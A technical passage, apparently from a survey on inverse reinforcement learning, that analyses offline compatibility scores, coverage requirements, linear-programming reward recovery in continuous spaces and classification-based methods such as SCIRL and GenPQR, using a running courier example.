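3. Plan backward from the last step with optimistic values. For a covered combination, use the estimated probabilities. For any other, send the agent to whichever next state has the highest value. This gives an upper figure Ĵ*_M(r) for the best return.
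4. Plan again, but now send uncovered combinations to the next state with the lowest value. This gives a lower figure Ĵ*_m(r).
5. Compute Ĉ^w(r) = Ĵ*_M(r) − Ĵ^E(r) and Ĉ^b(r) = Ĵ*_m(r) − Ĵ^E(r).
6. Compare each with the cut-off and return two yes-or-no answers.

Steps 3 and 4 are an existing method, extended value iteration. In step 3 the value of an uncovered action is

Q_h(s,a) = r_h(s,a) + max_{s'} max_{a'} Q_{h+1}(s',a'),

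and step 4 replaces the maximum over s' with a minimum. In both passes the agent still picks its own best action a'. Optimistic planning produces the worst-case score because the expert gives up most when the actions she avoided lead somewhere good. For the marsh reward, the track is worth 1 in the optimistic pass and 0 in the pessimistic one, which reproduces the range in the table. One reward takes computing time of order HS²A.

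Lazzati and colleagues count it as an advantage that this algorithm, unlike their 2024 ones, works even if the behaviour data omit the expert's own actions. That is true only if the expert's return stays fixed at its observed value. The algorithm and the proof keep it fixed, but the definitions let it change with the model. Suppose the behaviour data contain only the track, while the courier takes the road and sells. By definition, the sale reward then has a worst-case score of ½, because in some model in P_𝒵 the road leads to the marsh. The algorithm returns 0, and more data will not remove the difference. Its answer is more sensible, since the courier's own trips show where the road leads. But its best-case estimate is −½, which is not a possible score. Estimating the transitions from both batches together removes the discrepancy. The 2025 paper mentions this option but leaves it out to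 keep the analysis simple.

### The cost of rare pairs

The guarantee depends on d_min, the smallest positive probability with which π^b visits any combination of state, action and step. To get both scores within ε for every bounded reward, CATY-OFF-IRL needs the same number of expert demonstrations as CATY-IRL in a tabular MDP. In addition it needs about

H⁴ · log(1/δ) · (S + log(1/δ)) / (ε² · d_min)

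behaviour trips, up to constants and logarithmic factors. A further term of roughly log(1/δ)/d_min allows for the wait until the rarest combination appears in the data at all. For a single reward the main term becomes H⁵·log²(1/δ)/(ε²·d_min). The factor S disappears because the learner then only has to predict the averages of particular value functions. The extra H comes from splitting the data into a separate batch for each step.

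The number of states also enters through d_min, since 1/d_min is at least SA if π^b covers every state-action pair. (The paper reverses this inequality too.) With H = 10, S = 100, four actions and ε = 1, perfectly even coverage gives about 4 × 10⁸ trips before constants and logarithms, ten times the online rate. If the rarest pair appears in one trip in a million, the figure is 10¹².

Part of this data requirement comes from the definition of the two scores, so a better algorithm could not avoid it. For a traveller who never takes the track, the marsh reward has a worst-case score of 1. For a traveller who takes it on one day in a million, the track belongs to 𝒵, and the worst-case score drops to the true value of ½. A learner with a thousand recorded days will almost certainly see the same data from both travellers. To estimate the score with an error below ¼ in both cases with probability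 1 − δ, a learner needs at least about 10⁶ × ln((1 − δ)/δ) days, which is 2.9 million for δ = 0.05. The feasible set has the same defect in large environments, where one rare choice by the expert can move it by a fixed distance.

PIRLO, an algorithm from *Offline Inverse RL*, handles limited data more gradually. It surrounds each estimated transition distribution with a margin that shrinks as data accumulate, and it places no constraint on the distributions for state-action pairs missing from the data. It certifies a reward only if the expert's action is best in every state she visits, even when her action is evaluated under the least favourable allowed model and each alternative under the most favourable one. It rules out a reward only if her action is worse than some alternative even with these choices reversed. With high probability, every reward PIRLO certifies is feasible and every reward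 it rules out is infeasible, even while its two sets are far from R^w and R^b.

PIRLO can therefore confirm that some rewards are exactly feasible, which is impossible with an estimated score. For example, it confirms the track penalty because that reward is feasible wherever the track might lead. However, PIRLO's bound has an additional term that grows with H⁶, and the recorded trips must include every state the expert visits, whereas CATY-OFF-IRL needs only her average return. Lazzati and colleagues also ran PIRLO on highway driving data to check rewards that a person can interpret.

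### The "bitter lesson"

Often the expert's trips are the only data, and if she never varies her actions, they contain nothing about the alternatives. *Offline Inverse RL* draws a consequence from this under the heading "A Bitter Lesson". Every reward in R^w must then satisfy

r_h(s, π_h^E(s)) ≥ r_h(s,a)

for every action a in every state the expert visits. A learner can certify only rewards under which her action already pays the most at that moment.

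One particular model explains why. Nothing in her trips contradicts a world in which every action she avoided leads to the same places as the one she took. In that world an agent can take the highest immediate reward at every step and still pass through the same states as the expert. Comparing the two returns gives a lower bound on the worst-case score,

C^w(r) ≥ Σ_h Σ_s d_h^E(s) · ( max_a r_h(s,a) − r_h(s, π_h^E(s)) ),

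where d_h^E(s) is the probability that she is in state s at step h. If the worst-case score is zero, every term on the right must be zero too.

The track bonus is one of the rewards this excludes. Under that reward, the courier gives up ½ at the depot because the track puts her sale at risk. People often act for such reasons, and IRL is supposed to recover them. A learner that accepts only certified rewards cannot attribute any such sacrifice to her. Lazzati and colleagues remark that IRL then comes close to behavioural cloning, which simply trains an imitator to repeat the expert's actions. The learner has no grounds to reject the track bonus either, because it remains in R^b.

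Records of trips by someone less predictable solve the problem. If they show that the track ends in the marsh half the time, the worst-case score of the track bonus falls from ½ to 0. More generally, whenever the learner knows where an alternative action leads, and that differs from where the expert's action leads, some reward function in R^w gives the alternative a higher immediate reward.

Without such data, the learner can raise the threshold. A reward with C^w(r) ≤ Δ can be higher for actions the expert avoided, as long as the excess, averaged over her trips and summed over the steps, is at most Δ. At Δ = ½ this admits the track bonus. It also admits a reward of ½ for taking the track and 0 for everything else, under which the courier actually loses ½. Both rewards have a worst-case score of ½, but the best-case score is 0 for the first and ½ for the second. The higher threshold admits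 goals that involve planning ahead, but the learner can then guarantee only that the expert is within Δ of optimal.

### Coverage by features instead of pairs

Lazzati and colleagues restrict CATY-OFF-IRL to tabular MDPs and leave the linear case open. Their definitions treat each state-action pair separately, but in a continuous environment a recorded state almost never occurs twice. Each pair then has probability zero, so d_min is zero and the bound is infinite. The scores also become useless, because under P_𝒵 nearly every action could lead anywhere.

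In a linear MDP the learner knows much more than this. In the example of the courier with a thousand depots, a route's features are (q, 1 − q), where q is the probability of reaching the town. Suppose half the recorded trips use routes with q = 0.9 and the other half use routes with q = 0.3. Nobody has tried a route with q = 0.5, so by the tabular definition its transition probabilities are unknown. But its features are one third of (0.9, 0.1) plus two thirds of (0.3, 0.7). By linearity, its transition probabilities are the same mixture of those of the recorded routes, so the data determine them completely.

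Offline reinforcement learning has measures of coverage that work better in large environments. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) defines single-policy concentrability as the largest ratio, over state-action pairs, of how often the optimal policy visits a pair to how often the behaviour policy does. In a tabular MDP, if this ratio C* is finite, about SH²C*/ε² samples are enough to learn a near-optimal policy. If it is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the behaviour policy.

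A ratio can stay small when d_min vanishes. If a traveller tosses a coin between road and track in each of a million villages, d_min is one in two million, but a policy that always takes the track has a ratio of only 2. However, the ratio ignores features, so it misjudges a dataset's quality when the learner uses function approximation, as *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) notes for one-step problems. For the untried route with q = 0.5, the ratio is infinite. The feature-based measure φᵀΣ⁻¹φ, where Σ is the average of φφᵀ over the recorded pairs, equals 10/9 for that route, so the data cover it well.

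A margin that widens gradually with φᵀΣ⁻¹φ, in the manner of PIRLO, looks more promising than the obvious next step of replacing 𝒵 with the set of feature directions in the data. With that replacement, the best and worst cases would range over all linear models that agree with the truth in those directions. The smallest non-zero eigenvalue of Σ, which measures how well the data cover the rarest direction, would probably replace d_min. Its inverse can be as small as the number of directions, which is at most d, instead of SA. But a direction that appears once in a million trips would still make the scores jump.

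Planning would also have to change, because extended value iteration picks a destination for each uncovered pair independently. In a linear MDP the same measures μ_h govern all pairs, so a choice for one restricts the others. Che describes how offline reinforcement learning avoids over-optimistic values for poorly covered pairs by subtracting an uncertainty term from the learner's estimates. In a linear MDP, the quantity the learner fits at each step stays linear. Planning once with the term subtracted and once with it added should give lower and upper bounds on J*(r), and so a range for the score.

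How narrow that range is depends on which policies the data cover, and IRL needs broader coverage than ordinary offline learning. According to *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), recent work has weakened the usual assumption from coverage of all policies to coverage of one. That is enough to reject a reward, because the learner needs only one policy that beats the expert by more than Δ. To accept a reward, the learner has to show that no policy does. This requires data on every policy the reward might favour, unless the reward for untried actions is so low that it doesn't matter where they lead, which is the bitter lesson again. A class of many rewards requires still broader coverage, since each reward can favour different policies.

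No one appears to have published a sample bound for offline compatibility scores in linear MDPs. The nearest attempt, by Kim and colleagues, uses neural networks and checks the optimality constraints only on the recorded pairs. Dropping the other constraints can only enlarge the set of feasible rewards, so the method resembles the best case. It has no convergence guarantee.

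## Linear constraints for continuous states and neural networks

CATY-IRL and its offline version solve a separate planning problem for every candidate reward. Linear programming, which optimises a linear quantity under linear constraints, can replace these with a single problem that solves for the reward together with a value function that proves the expert optimal under it. The same constraints apply to continuous states and actions, and they can also be used to train neural networks, though with much weaker guarantees.

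### How a value function proves the expert optimal

Research on these linear programs usually assumes that a task runs forever and discounts later rewards. A reward received t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is a fixed number below 1.

Suppose the courier is always either in the town or in the marsh. Each day she stays where she is or moves to the other place, and γ = ½. She starts in the town and never leaves it. A reward consists of four numbers: r_TT for staying in the town, r_TM for moving from the town to the marsh, r_MM for staying in the marsh and r_MT for moving back. Now take any two numbers v_T and v_M that satisfy the Bellman inequalities:

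v_T ≥ r_TT + ½v_T and v_T ≥ r_TM + ½v_M,

v_M ≥ r_MM + ½v_M and v_M ≥ r_MT + ½v_T.

Then no policy can earn more than v_T. To prove this, let n_TT be the discounted number of days on which a policy stays in the town, and define n_TM, n_MM and n_MT in the same way. Multiply each inequality by its own n, add them up and collect the terms with v on the left. The coefficient of v_T is

n_TT + n_TM − ½(n_TT + n_MT).

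The first two terms count the days in the town. The bracket counts the days that end there, each of which leads to a day in the town that counts half as much. Only the first day has no day before it, so the coefficient is 1. The coefficient of v_M is 0, because the courier does not start in the marsh. What remains is

v_T ≥ n_TT·r_TT + n_TM·r_TM + n_MM·r_MM + n_MT·r_MT = J^π(r).

The lowest such limit is J*(r) itself, because the best values that any policy can achieve from each place satisfy all four inequalities. This is an instance of linear programming duality: the highest return over all occupancy measures equals the lowest limit over all value functions. A reward is therefore feasible exactly when some v satisfies the Bellman inequalities and its starting value equals the expert's return. More generally, the non-compatibility score is the smallest possible difference between the two:

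C(r) = min over valid v of ( v(start) − J^E(r) ).

Allowing a difference of up to Δ gives the compatible set at threshold Δ.

The courier earns r_TT·(1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 2r_TT. With v_T set to this value, the other inequalities require v_M to be at least 2r_MM, at least r_MT + r_TT, and at most 4r_TT − 2r_TM. Such a number exists exactly when

r_TM + r_MM ≤ 2r_TT and 2r_TM + r_MT ≤ 3r_TT.

The first condition means that she can't gain by moving to the marsh for good, and the second that she can't gain by going back and forth. The solver finds both without listing any policies.

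The value function does not have to be accurate away from the expert's path. If staying in the town gives a reward of 1 and everything else gives 0, any v_M from 1 to 4 completes the proof, although the marsh's true value is 1.

### Continuous states and actions

In a continuous environment, v becomes a function, and each of the infinitely many state-action pairs adds an inequality. *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* (Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues, 2024) proves that the characterisation still holds if the environment is smooth enough. The state and action spaces must be closed and bounded. The cost must be Lipschitz, meaning it changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in state and action. The average of any Lipschitz function over the next state must also be Lipschitz. Many systems with Gaussian noise meet these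 conditions, and the transitions do not have to be linear in known features.

Their paper uses costs, which are rewards with the opposite sign, so the expert minimises and the inequalities turn round. For a cost c and a value function u, define the slack of a state-action pair as

g(x,a) = c(x,a) + γ·E[u(x')] − u(x),

where x' is the random next state. A cost is feasible exactly when some Lipschitz u makes the slack non-negative everywhere and zero in total over the expert's discounted visits. Her policy may be random or depend on the past, since the conditions involve only her occupancy measure.

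Kamoutsi and colleagues then relax both conditions by ε. The slack must be at least −ε everywhere, and its total over the expert's visits must be at most ε. They prove that a cost meets the relaxed conditions exactly when the expert's own cost is within

ε·(2 − γ)/(1 − γ)

of the lowest possible. The relaxed set is therefore a compatible set, with this number as its threshold Δ. At γ = 0.99 the threshold is 101ε.

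Constant costs, including zero, satisfy all of these conditions. Kamoutsi and colleagues exclude them with a normalisation that requires the slack, integrated over all states and actions, to equal 1. For a constant cost, u must also be constant, so the slack is zero everywhere and can't integrate to 1. This argument holds only if every region is reachable from the start. In a region that no policy can reach, u can take other values and produce slack even for the zero cost. The normalisation also doesn't remove one kind of ambiguity. For any function w, adding w(x) − γE[w(x')] to the cost changes every policy's total by the same amount, and adding w to u then leaves the slack unchanged.

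The relaxation also weakens the normalisation. Let V be the volume of the state-action space. The zero cost, combined with a constant u of −1/((1 − γ)V), has a slack of 1/V everywhere. It therefore satisfies the normalised conditions once ε reaches 1/((1 − γ)V). A solution with an ε near this value may contain no information about the expert's goals.

Two recent papers from control theory use the same linear formulation over occupancy measures. *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems* (2025) applies it to states and actions that fill a box. *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems* (2026) deals with trivial costs without normalisation. It assumes that the non-optimal state-action pairs have non-zero volume, which rules out a true cost of zero.

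### Checking finitely many constraints

A computer can't search over all functions or check infinitely many inequalities. Kamoutsi and colleagues first limit the functions by writing the cost as a weighted sum of n_c known features and the value function as a weighted sum of n_u others, with the total size of each set of weights at most θ. The program minimizes ε over these weights. If the expert's true cost and value function are both such sums, the smallest ε is zero. Otherwise it is at most a constant times the approximation error, measured in both values and slopes. The constant grows like 1/(1 − γ)² for large θ, so at γ = 0.99 a small error in the features can make the bound useless.

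Next they draw N random state-action pairs and impose the inequality only at those pairs. This is called the scenario approach. It works because the solution of a convex program with n unknowns depends on only about n of its constraints. If the solution satisfies many more random constraints than that, a new random constraint is unlikely to contradict it. With n = n_c + n_u + 1, the solution violates the constraints on a share of at most p of the sampling distribution, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

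N ≥ (2/p)·log(1/δ) + 2n + (2n/p)·log(2/p).

For n = 13, p = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, about 14,400 samples are enough in any dimension.

Violations at a small share of pairs can still matter, since a policy might exploit those pairs. To limit the size of each violation, Kamoutsi and colleagues use a result from *Performance Bounds for the Scenario Approach* (2013). Suppose the slack changes by at most L per unit of distance. If the constraint fails by more than ε at one pair, it also fails at every pair in a ball of radius ε/L around it. If the chance of sampling a pair from each such ball is more than p, a solution that violates the constraints on a share of at most p of the pairs, weighted by their chance of being sampled, can't violate them by more than ε anywhere.

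This step brings the dimension back. In a space with D measurements for state and action together, a ball of radius ε/L has a probability of about (ε/L)^D, so the required number of samples grows roughly as

n·(L/ε)^D,

up to logarithms. Take n = 13, δ = 0.05 and L/ε = 100, and set p to exactly 100^{−D}. Two measurements then require 2.6 million samples, and six require 7 × 10¹⁴. Doubling the number of features roughly doubles both figures. The paper's formula for L also contains the square roots of n_c and n_u, but the limit θ on the sum of the absolute weights makes these factors unnecessary. Dexter, Bello and Honorio (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous State Space with Formal Guarantees*, had earlier represented unknown continuous dynamics with orthonormal basis functions. According to Kamoutsi and colleagues, their method has a similar exponential dependence on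 the dimension of the state space.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the cost that the program returns meets the relaxed conditions at ε̃ + ε, where ε̃ is the value the solver found. This cost is not guaranteed to be close to the expert's true cost. The guarantee does not cover other costs that satisfy the same N constraints, because the argument about random constraints applies only to the optimal solution.

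A regular grid gives a stronger guarantee here, with far fewer constraints than the 2.6 million random ones. In a unit square with L/ε = 100, every pair lies within ε/L of one of 100 × 100 evenly spaced points. Any cost and value function that satisfy the constraints at those 10,000 points satisfy them everywhere to within ε. This holds for every cost the features can represent. The grid also grows exponentially with the dimension, so high-dimensional problems remain intractable. But random sampling has a clear advantage only if the user can accept violations on a small share of the space.

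Kamoutsi and colleagues suggest sampling more often where the expert goes, which might avoid the exponential growth. But this could miss the constraints that rule out better alternatives, because the expert never tests them. For example, if the courier never leaves the town, we can't tell whether leaving would be better by checking only her own choices.

When the transitions are unknown, the method needs a generative model. The learner draws several next states for each sampled pair and averages over them, and it estimates the expert's total cost from recorded trajectories. The number of trajectories in the guarantee is

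8K²θ²n_c·ln(8n_c/δ) / ((1 − γ)²ε²),

where K is the largest absolute value of any cost feature. The dimension D does not appear, so the exponential growth affects the number of simulator queries but not the number of demonstrations. CATY-IRL has the same advantage for linear rewards.

Kamoutsi and colleagues tested their method on a problem with one state variable, x, and one action, a. A controller tries to keep x near zero, despite noise, without making large corrections. The next state is x' = −1.5x + a + noise, the true cost is x² + a², and both x and a lie between −10 and 10. They used nine polynomial features for the cost and three for the value function. In 1,000 runs, the learned cost met the relaxed conditions more often as N grew, and the programs needed far fewer samples than the theory requires. When the transitions were unknown, reaching the same confidence took many more sampled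 pairs.

With γ = 0.99 and a volume of 400, the zero cost satisfies this program's normalised conditions at ε = 0.25, so the results are informative only for ε below 0.25. The experiment also can't test the growth with dimension, since it has only two measurements.

### Offline data and imperfect demonstrators

*A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adapts the linear program to an expert's recorded trajectories, with no simulator or exploration. Its environments are tabular. The program replaces the occupancy measure and the transitions with recorded frequencies, and loosens the constraints to allow for errors in those frequencies. The rewards that satisfy these constraints form a polytope, from which a solver can pick the reward that most favours the expert over another policy, such as a random one.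 Human judgements about which of two trajectories is better add further linear constraints.

With N trajectories, the program guarantees that the expert is optimal to within an error of order B·√(SA/N), plus terms for the allowed gap and the finite length of the recordings. This compares her with policies that visit each state-action pair at most B times as often as she does. The guarantee is sound only for policies that stay on the pairs she visits, although Kim and colleagues present it as covering every policy once B is large enough. If she never varies her actions, the only such policy is her own. The proof expresses each policy's visits as multiples of the expert's, which is impossible for a pair she never visits. The program sets the reward of such pairs to zero and places no constraint on them. For the courier who never leaves the town, it therefore accepts a reward of −1 for staying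 there, however much data it has, even though leaving would be better.

The linear program remains linear if the reward and value function are linear in a limited number of parameters. Kim and colleagues left neural networks to future work, and the 2026 paper by Kim and colleagues takes them up. Each of that paper's K imperfect demonstrators has an occupancy measure d_k and a declared maximum loss ε_k. The paper multiplies returns by 1 − γ, so that the entries of an occupancy measure add up to 1. A reward r is then acceptable if some value function v satisfies

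(1 − γ)·E[v(s_0)] − Σ_{s,a} d_k(s,a)·r(s,a) ≤ ε_k for every demonstrator k,

v(s) ≥ r(s,a) + γ·E[v(s')] for every state and action,

where s_0 is the starting state. One value function serves all the demonstrators, because the highest return under r does not depend on who is demonstrating. The acceptable rewards are therefore the intersection of K compatible sets.

The declared losses let the linear program treat demonstrators differently. Suppose one demonstrator nearly always makes the right choice between two actions, while many others always make the wrong one. A maximum-entropy method whose settings depend only on the declared losses can favour the wrong action because the bad demonstrations outweigh the good ones. In the linear program, a bad demonstrator with a declared loss of 1 has no influence, since no normalised reward allows a larger loss. Kim and colleagues prove that both maximum-entropy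 and ranking methods can stay wrong by a constant amount in this way, even when their own bound is arbitrarily small. The program has this advantage only if someone knows which demonstrator is good.

### What the recovery theorems guarantee

Suppose none of the demonstrators is optimal. Let d* be the occupancy measure of the truly optimal policy, and let C*(r) be the loss of that policy under a reward r. Kim and colleagues measure success by the gap, which is the largest value of C*(r) over all acceptable rewards. A gap of zero means that the optimal policy is optimal under every acceptable reward. Their two theorems assume that the declared losses are correct, so the constraints never exclude a target reward.

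The first theorem bounds the gap by

min over weighted averages of ( ‖Σ_k λ_k d_k − d*‖_1 + Σ_k λ_k ε_k ),

where the weights λ_k are non-negative and add up to 1. A weighted average of demonstrators loses at most the weighted average of their declared losses. Switching from it to the optimal policy changes the return by at most the distance between the occupancy measures, because no reward entry exceeds 1. The bound is small only if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally.

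The second theorem does not require the demonstrators' behaviour to resemble d*. It requires every reward r̃ with C*(r̃) > δ to have a matching reference reward r′, under which the optimal policy is optimal, and a matching demonstrator k. Two conditions must hold:

1. The optimal policy's lead over demonstrator k is larger under r̃ than under r′.
2. Demonstrator k's loss under r′ lies between ε_k − δ and ε_k.

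The gap is then at most δ. Under r̃, demonstrator k's loss is C*(r̃) plus the amount by which the optimal policy outperforms k. The first term exceeds δ and the second exceeds ε_k − δ, so the loss exceeds ε_k and the constraint excludes r̃. A finite number of demonstrators is enough if the conditions hold for every reward with C*(r̃) ≥ δ.

Kim and colleagues describe this theorem as requiring coverage but no near-optimal demonstrator. That is true of the distance between behaviours, but the theorem's conditions still require a small declared loss. Mixing a constant reward with a little of a reward under which the optimal policy is the worst possible puts all returns within a narrow range w, and the optimal policy loses w. If w is no larger than any ε_k, no demonstrator can lose more than her declared amount, so no constraint excludes the mixture. The gap is therefore at least the smallest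 ε_k, provided that a mixture with that range exists. This is the same problem of scale as before, and making the entries of a reward sum to 1 does not solve it.

The constraints can accept the reverse of the true reward, as an example with two villages shows. The courier starts in either village with equal probability, and in both villages the true reward is ½ for taking the road and 0 for taking the track. One demonstrator takes the road only in the first village, and another only in the second. Each loses ¼ on average and declares exactly that loss. If the reward is reversed, so that the track earns ½ and the road 0, each demonstrator still loses ¼. The reversed reward is therefore acceptable too, although the policy that is optimal for the true reward would lose ½ under it.

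The extra information must come from the baseline that Kim and colleagues use to select a reward. If the baseline is a policy that always takes the track, the reward that most favours the demonstrators over it is exactly the true reward. The constraints alone could not determine whether the road or the track is better, so the result depends on the assumption that the baseline is bad.

This matters for interpreting the grid experiment with 20 portals. Twenty demonstrators who each knew a single portal brought the learned reward's C* down to 0.043. In a second version, demonstrator k knew the first k portals, so the twentieth demonstrator was optimal. The learned reward's C* improved from 0.428 to 0.002, while the maximum-entropy method's improved from 0.594 to 0.330. Both versions used the tabular linear program, with 100 trajectories of 40 steps from each demonstrator.

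The first result supports the combination of constraints and baseline, but not recovery of the feasible set from the constraints alone. Kim and colleagues see it as confirming the second theorem, but the measured 0.043 belongs to only one selected reward. Every declared loss was 0.1, so by the argument about mixtures the worst acceptable reward still scored at least 0.1. A suitable mixture exists on these grids, for example with a reward for standing uselessly in a corner.

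### Training reward and value networks

For large environments, Kim and colleagues represent r and v with neural networks and turn the constraints into penalties. Training minimises a sum of three terms:

1. minus the demonstrators' average lead over the baseline under r;
2. a penalty when v's average starting value exceeds a demonstrator's return by more than ε_k;
3. a penalty when r(s,a) + γ·E[v(s')] exceeds v(s) at a recorded state-action pair.

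Each penalty is the square of the violation, so a small violation receives a very small penalty. Because the third term covers only recorded pairs, v no longer limits the return of every policy. An action that appears in no recording can receive a high reward without penalty, and an agent trained on that reward might choose it.

The third term is also less reliable when transitions are random. In a continuous environment, the same state-action pair seldom occurs twice, so the learner must replace the average E[v(s')] with the value of a single observed next state. A lucky outcome then looks like a violation even if the inequality holds on average. Text generation does not have this problem because the next state is always the text so far plus the chosen token.

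For tabular problems, Kim and colleagues propose a margin against unseen actions, requiring v(s) to exceed r(s,a) + γ·E[v(s')] by at least a fixed amount m at every state-action pair that no demonstrator visits. Any policy then loses at least m times the share of its time spent on such pairs, minus the smallest ε_k. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* chooses a central reward with a similar aim. But a large margin also penalises good actions that nobody demonstrated, so the learned reward increasingly favours imitation.

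The test with neural networks used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on arithmetic questions. A correct answer is a list of one to five calls to tools for addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and powers. Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" wherever the answer needed another. The baseline wrote "unknown" everywhere. After training on 2,000 questions, the model scored the correct answer to each of 200 new questions and a copy of that answer with one wrong tool name. With random scores, the correct answer would score higher half the time.

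The method preferred the correct answer in 70.2% of cases, against 32.3% for the maximum-entropy method, averaged over one to five demonstrators with ten runs for each number. The method's rate rose from 63.7% with one demonstrator to 75.2% with all five. The maximum-entropy method did worse than chance because it treats frequent behaviour as good, and most of the demonstrators' tool calls were placeholders.

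In this comparison, the new method has information that the other lacks. As in the two villages, the baseline repeats the demonstrators' mistakes and marks them as bad, so the demonstrators' correct calls stand out. This is a reasonable use of a baseline, and in practice a pretrained model could often serve as one. But the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the baseline from that of the declared losses. It also tests only whether the model ranks answers correctly. It doesn't include training a policy on the learned scores, which is when overrated unseen actions would do harm.

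The language model learned the advantage rather than separate reward and value functions. The advantage is r(s,a) + γ·E[v(s')] − v(s), where v is the best achievable value. It is zero for the best actions and negative for others, so the Bellman inequality becomes a penalty on positive outputs. In this version, if the baseline visits state-action pairs that no demonstrator visits, the network can reduce the loss without limit by lowering its output on those pairs. The loss then has no minimum, and the result depends on when training stops.

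The recovery theorems do not cover this training because they concern tabular environments with exact occupancy measures and hard constraints. The 2026 paper also gives no bound on how many demonstrations the networks need, referring instead to the 2024 analysis, which concerns finite state spaces. The declared losses also depend on the scale of the reward. Both experiments used ε_k = 0.1, although the entries of a reward summed to 1 in the grids and the advantage network had no such normalisation. When users have to tune these bounds, they can exclude the true reward by setting a value too low, or leave the choice mostly to the baseline by setting it too high.

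## Recovering a reward by supervised classification and regression

CATY-IRL classifies rewards by whether the expert is close enough to optimal under them. This section uses the word "classification" in its more common sense, where a learner trains a classifier to predict the expert's action from the state. The classifier only imitates the expert, but with some knowledge of where actions lead, the learner can turn it into a reward without planning for any candidate reward.

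*Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification* (Klein, Geist and colleagues, 2012) uses classification to recover a reward, assuming that the expert is deterministic and the reward is linear in known state features, r(s) = ⟨θ, φ(s)⟩. Let ψ^E(s,a) be the expected discounted sum of features when an agent takes action a in state s and then follows the expert. The value of that action is then ⟨θ, ψ^E(s,a)⟩. The paper's algorithm, SCIRL, uses these vectors as the features of a linear classifier, which looks for weights θ that give the expert's actions the highest scores. Those weights are also the parameters of the reward. The learner only has to evaluate the expert's policy.

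Their theorem bounds the non-compatibility score of the result, averaged over the states the expert visits, by

C/(1 − γ) · ( ε_Q + ε_c · 2γ‖r‖_∞/(1 − γ) ).

Here ε_c is the share of visited states where the classifier predicts the wrong action, ε_Q is the error from estimating ψ^E, and C measures how much more often other policies can visit a state than the expert does.

ε_Q is hard to keep small because ψ^E also covers actions the expert never takes. When only the expert's trajectories are available, Klein and colleagues assume that any other action only delays the expert's action by one step, so its vector is γ times the vector of the expert's action. On a simulated three-lane highway, SCIRL used this assumption to learn a reward from about a hundred recorded transitions. The resulting driving was about as good as that of Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship method, which had the exact transition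 model and took about a hundred times longer to run. A plain classifier trained on 400 transitions drove worse than SCIRL trained on about ten.

The theorem does not cover this shortcut, which also changes what the reward means. The expert's action now scores higher than every alternative by (1 − γ) times her expected total reward, so training only has to make that total large. With features that mark which grid cell the car is in, as in the highway test, the trained weights are never negative. The reward is then a weighted count of where the expert has been, and her dislike of collisions appears only as a lack of reward.

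### Log-probabilities as rewards

A second line of work assumes an expert who errs in a known way. A softmax expert chooses action a in state s with probability

π(a|s) = exp( Q(s,a) − V(s) ),

where

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ·E[V(s')] and V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s,a).

This is the soft-optimal expert of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour with the randomness β set to 1, so reward is measured in units of the noise's size. Machine-learning researchers derive the model from an agent that earns a bonus for varying its actions. Economists, who call it dynamic discrete choice, derive the same equations from an agent who optimises perfectly but whose reward includes random shocks that the observer can't see.

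Taking logarithms gives log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), so the frequencies of the actions show how far they differ in value.

The logarithm is also a valid reward. If r(s,a) = log π(a|s) and V = 0 everywhere, then Q = log π and V(s) = log Σ_a π(a|s) = log 1 = 0, as assumed. A softmax agent with this reward therefore behaves exactly like the expert.

Every other reward that explains her has the form

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + c(s) − γ·E[c(s')|s,a]

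for some function c of the state. The proof takes one line: if r explains her, then r = Q − γ·E[V(s')] = log π + V − γ·E[V(s')], so c is V. Adding c(s) and subtracting its discounted average in the next state is known as potential-based shaping.

The explicit formula for the stricter feasible set has the same form, but includes a free penalty for each action the expert never takes. The softmax model replaces that penalty with −log π(a|s), which the learner can estimate, so only one number per state remains unknown.

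### Choosing one reward

The learner has to know something about the reward in every state to remove the remaining freedom. *Deep PQR* (Geng, Nassif and colleagues, 2020) assumes an anchor action whose reward is known, typically doing nothing, which has a reward of zero. In its study of airlines, the anchor action is to stay out of a market.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) generalises this in a method named GenPQR, for "generalized policy-to-Q-to-reward". It fixes a weighted average of the rewards in each state,

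Σ_a ν(a|s)·r(s,a) = g(s),

where the user chooses the reference policy ν and the function g. An anchor action is the case in which ν puts all its weight on one action. With equal weights and g = 0, the rewards in each state add up to zero.

Substituting the shaping formula into this condition gives an equation for c:

c(s) = Σ_a ν(a|s)·( g(s) − log π(a|s) + γ·E[c(s')|s,a] ).

Apart from the sign, this is the equation for the value of following ν when each action pays log π − g. So let W be the corresponding action value, which solves

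W(s,a) = log π(a|s) − g(s) + γ·E[ Σ_{a'} ν(a'|s')·W(s',a') ].

The reward is then

r(s,a) = W(s,a) − Σ_{a'} ν(a'|s)·W(s,a') + g(s).

Because ν is fixed in advance, the equation for W contains no maximum and is linear. Solving it means evaluating one known policy.

Take the courier who is always in the town or the marsh and each day stays or moves to the other place, with γ = ½. Suppose she now stays in the town with probability 0.8 and in the marsh with probability 0.5. If moving is the anchor and earns nothing, the two equations for moving are

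W(town, move) = −1.609 + ½·W(marsh, move),

W(marsh, move) = −0.693 + ½·W(town, move).

The solutions are −2.608 and −1.997, and the rest follows. The last column repeats the calculation with staying as the anchor.

| Place and action | Probability | log π | W | Reward if moving earns 0 | Reward if staying earns 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town, stay | 0.8 | −0.223 | −1.527 | 1.081 | 0 |
| Town, move | 0.2 | −1.609 | −2.608 | 0 | −1.856 |
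| Marsh, stay | 0.5 | −0.693 | −1.692 | 0.305 | 0 |
| Marsh, move | 0.5 | −0.693 | −1.997 | 0 | 0.470 |

In the marsh, the courier is about equally likely to stay or move. With moving as the anchor, staying earns a reward of 0.305, which has to offset the better prospects she would have in the town if she moved.

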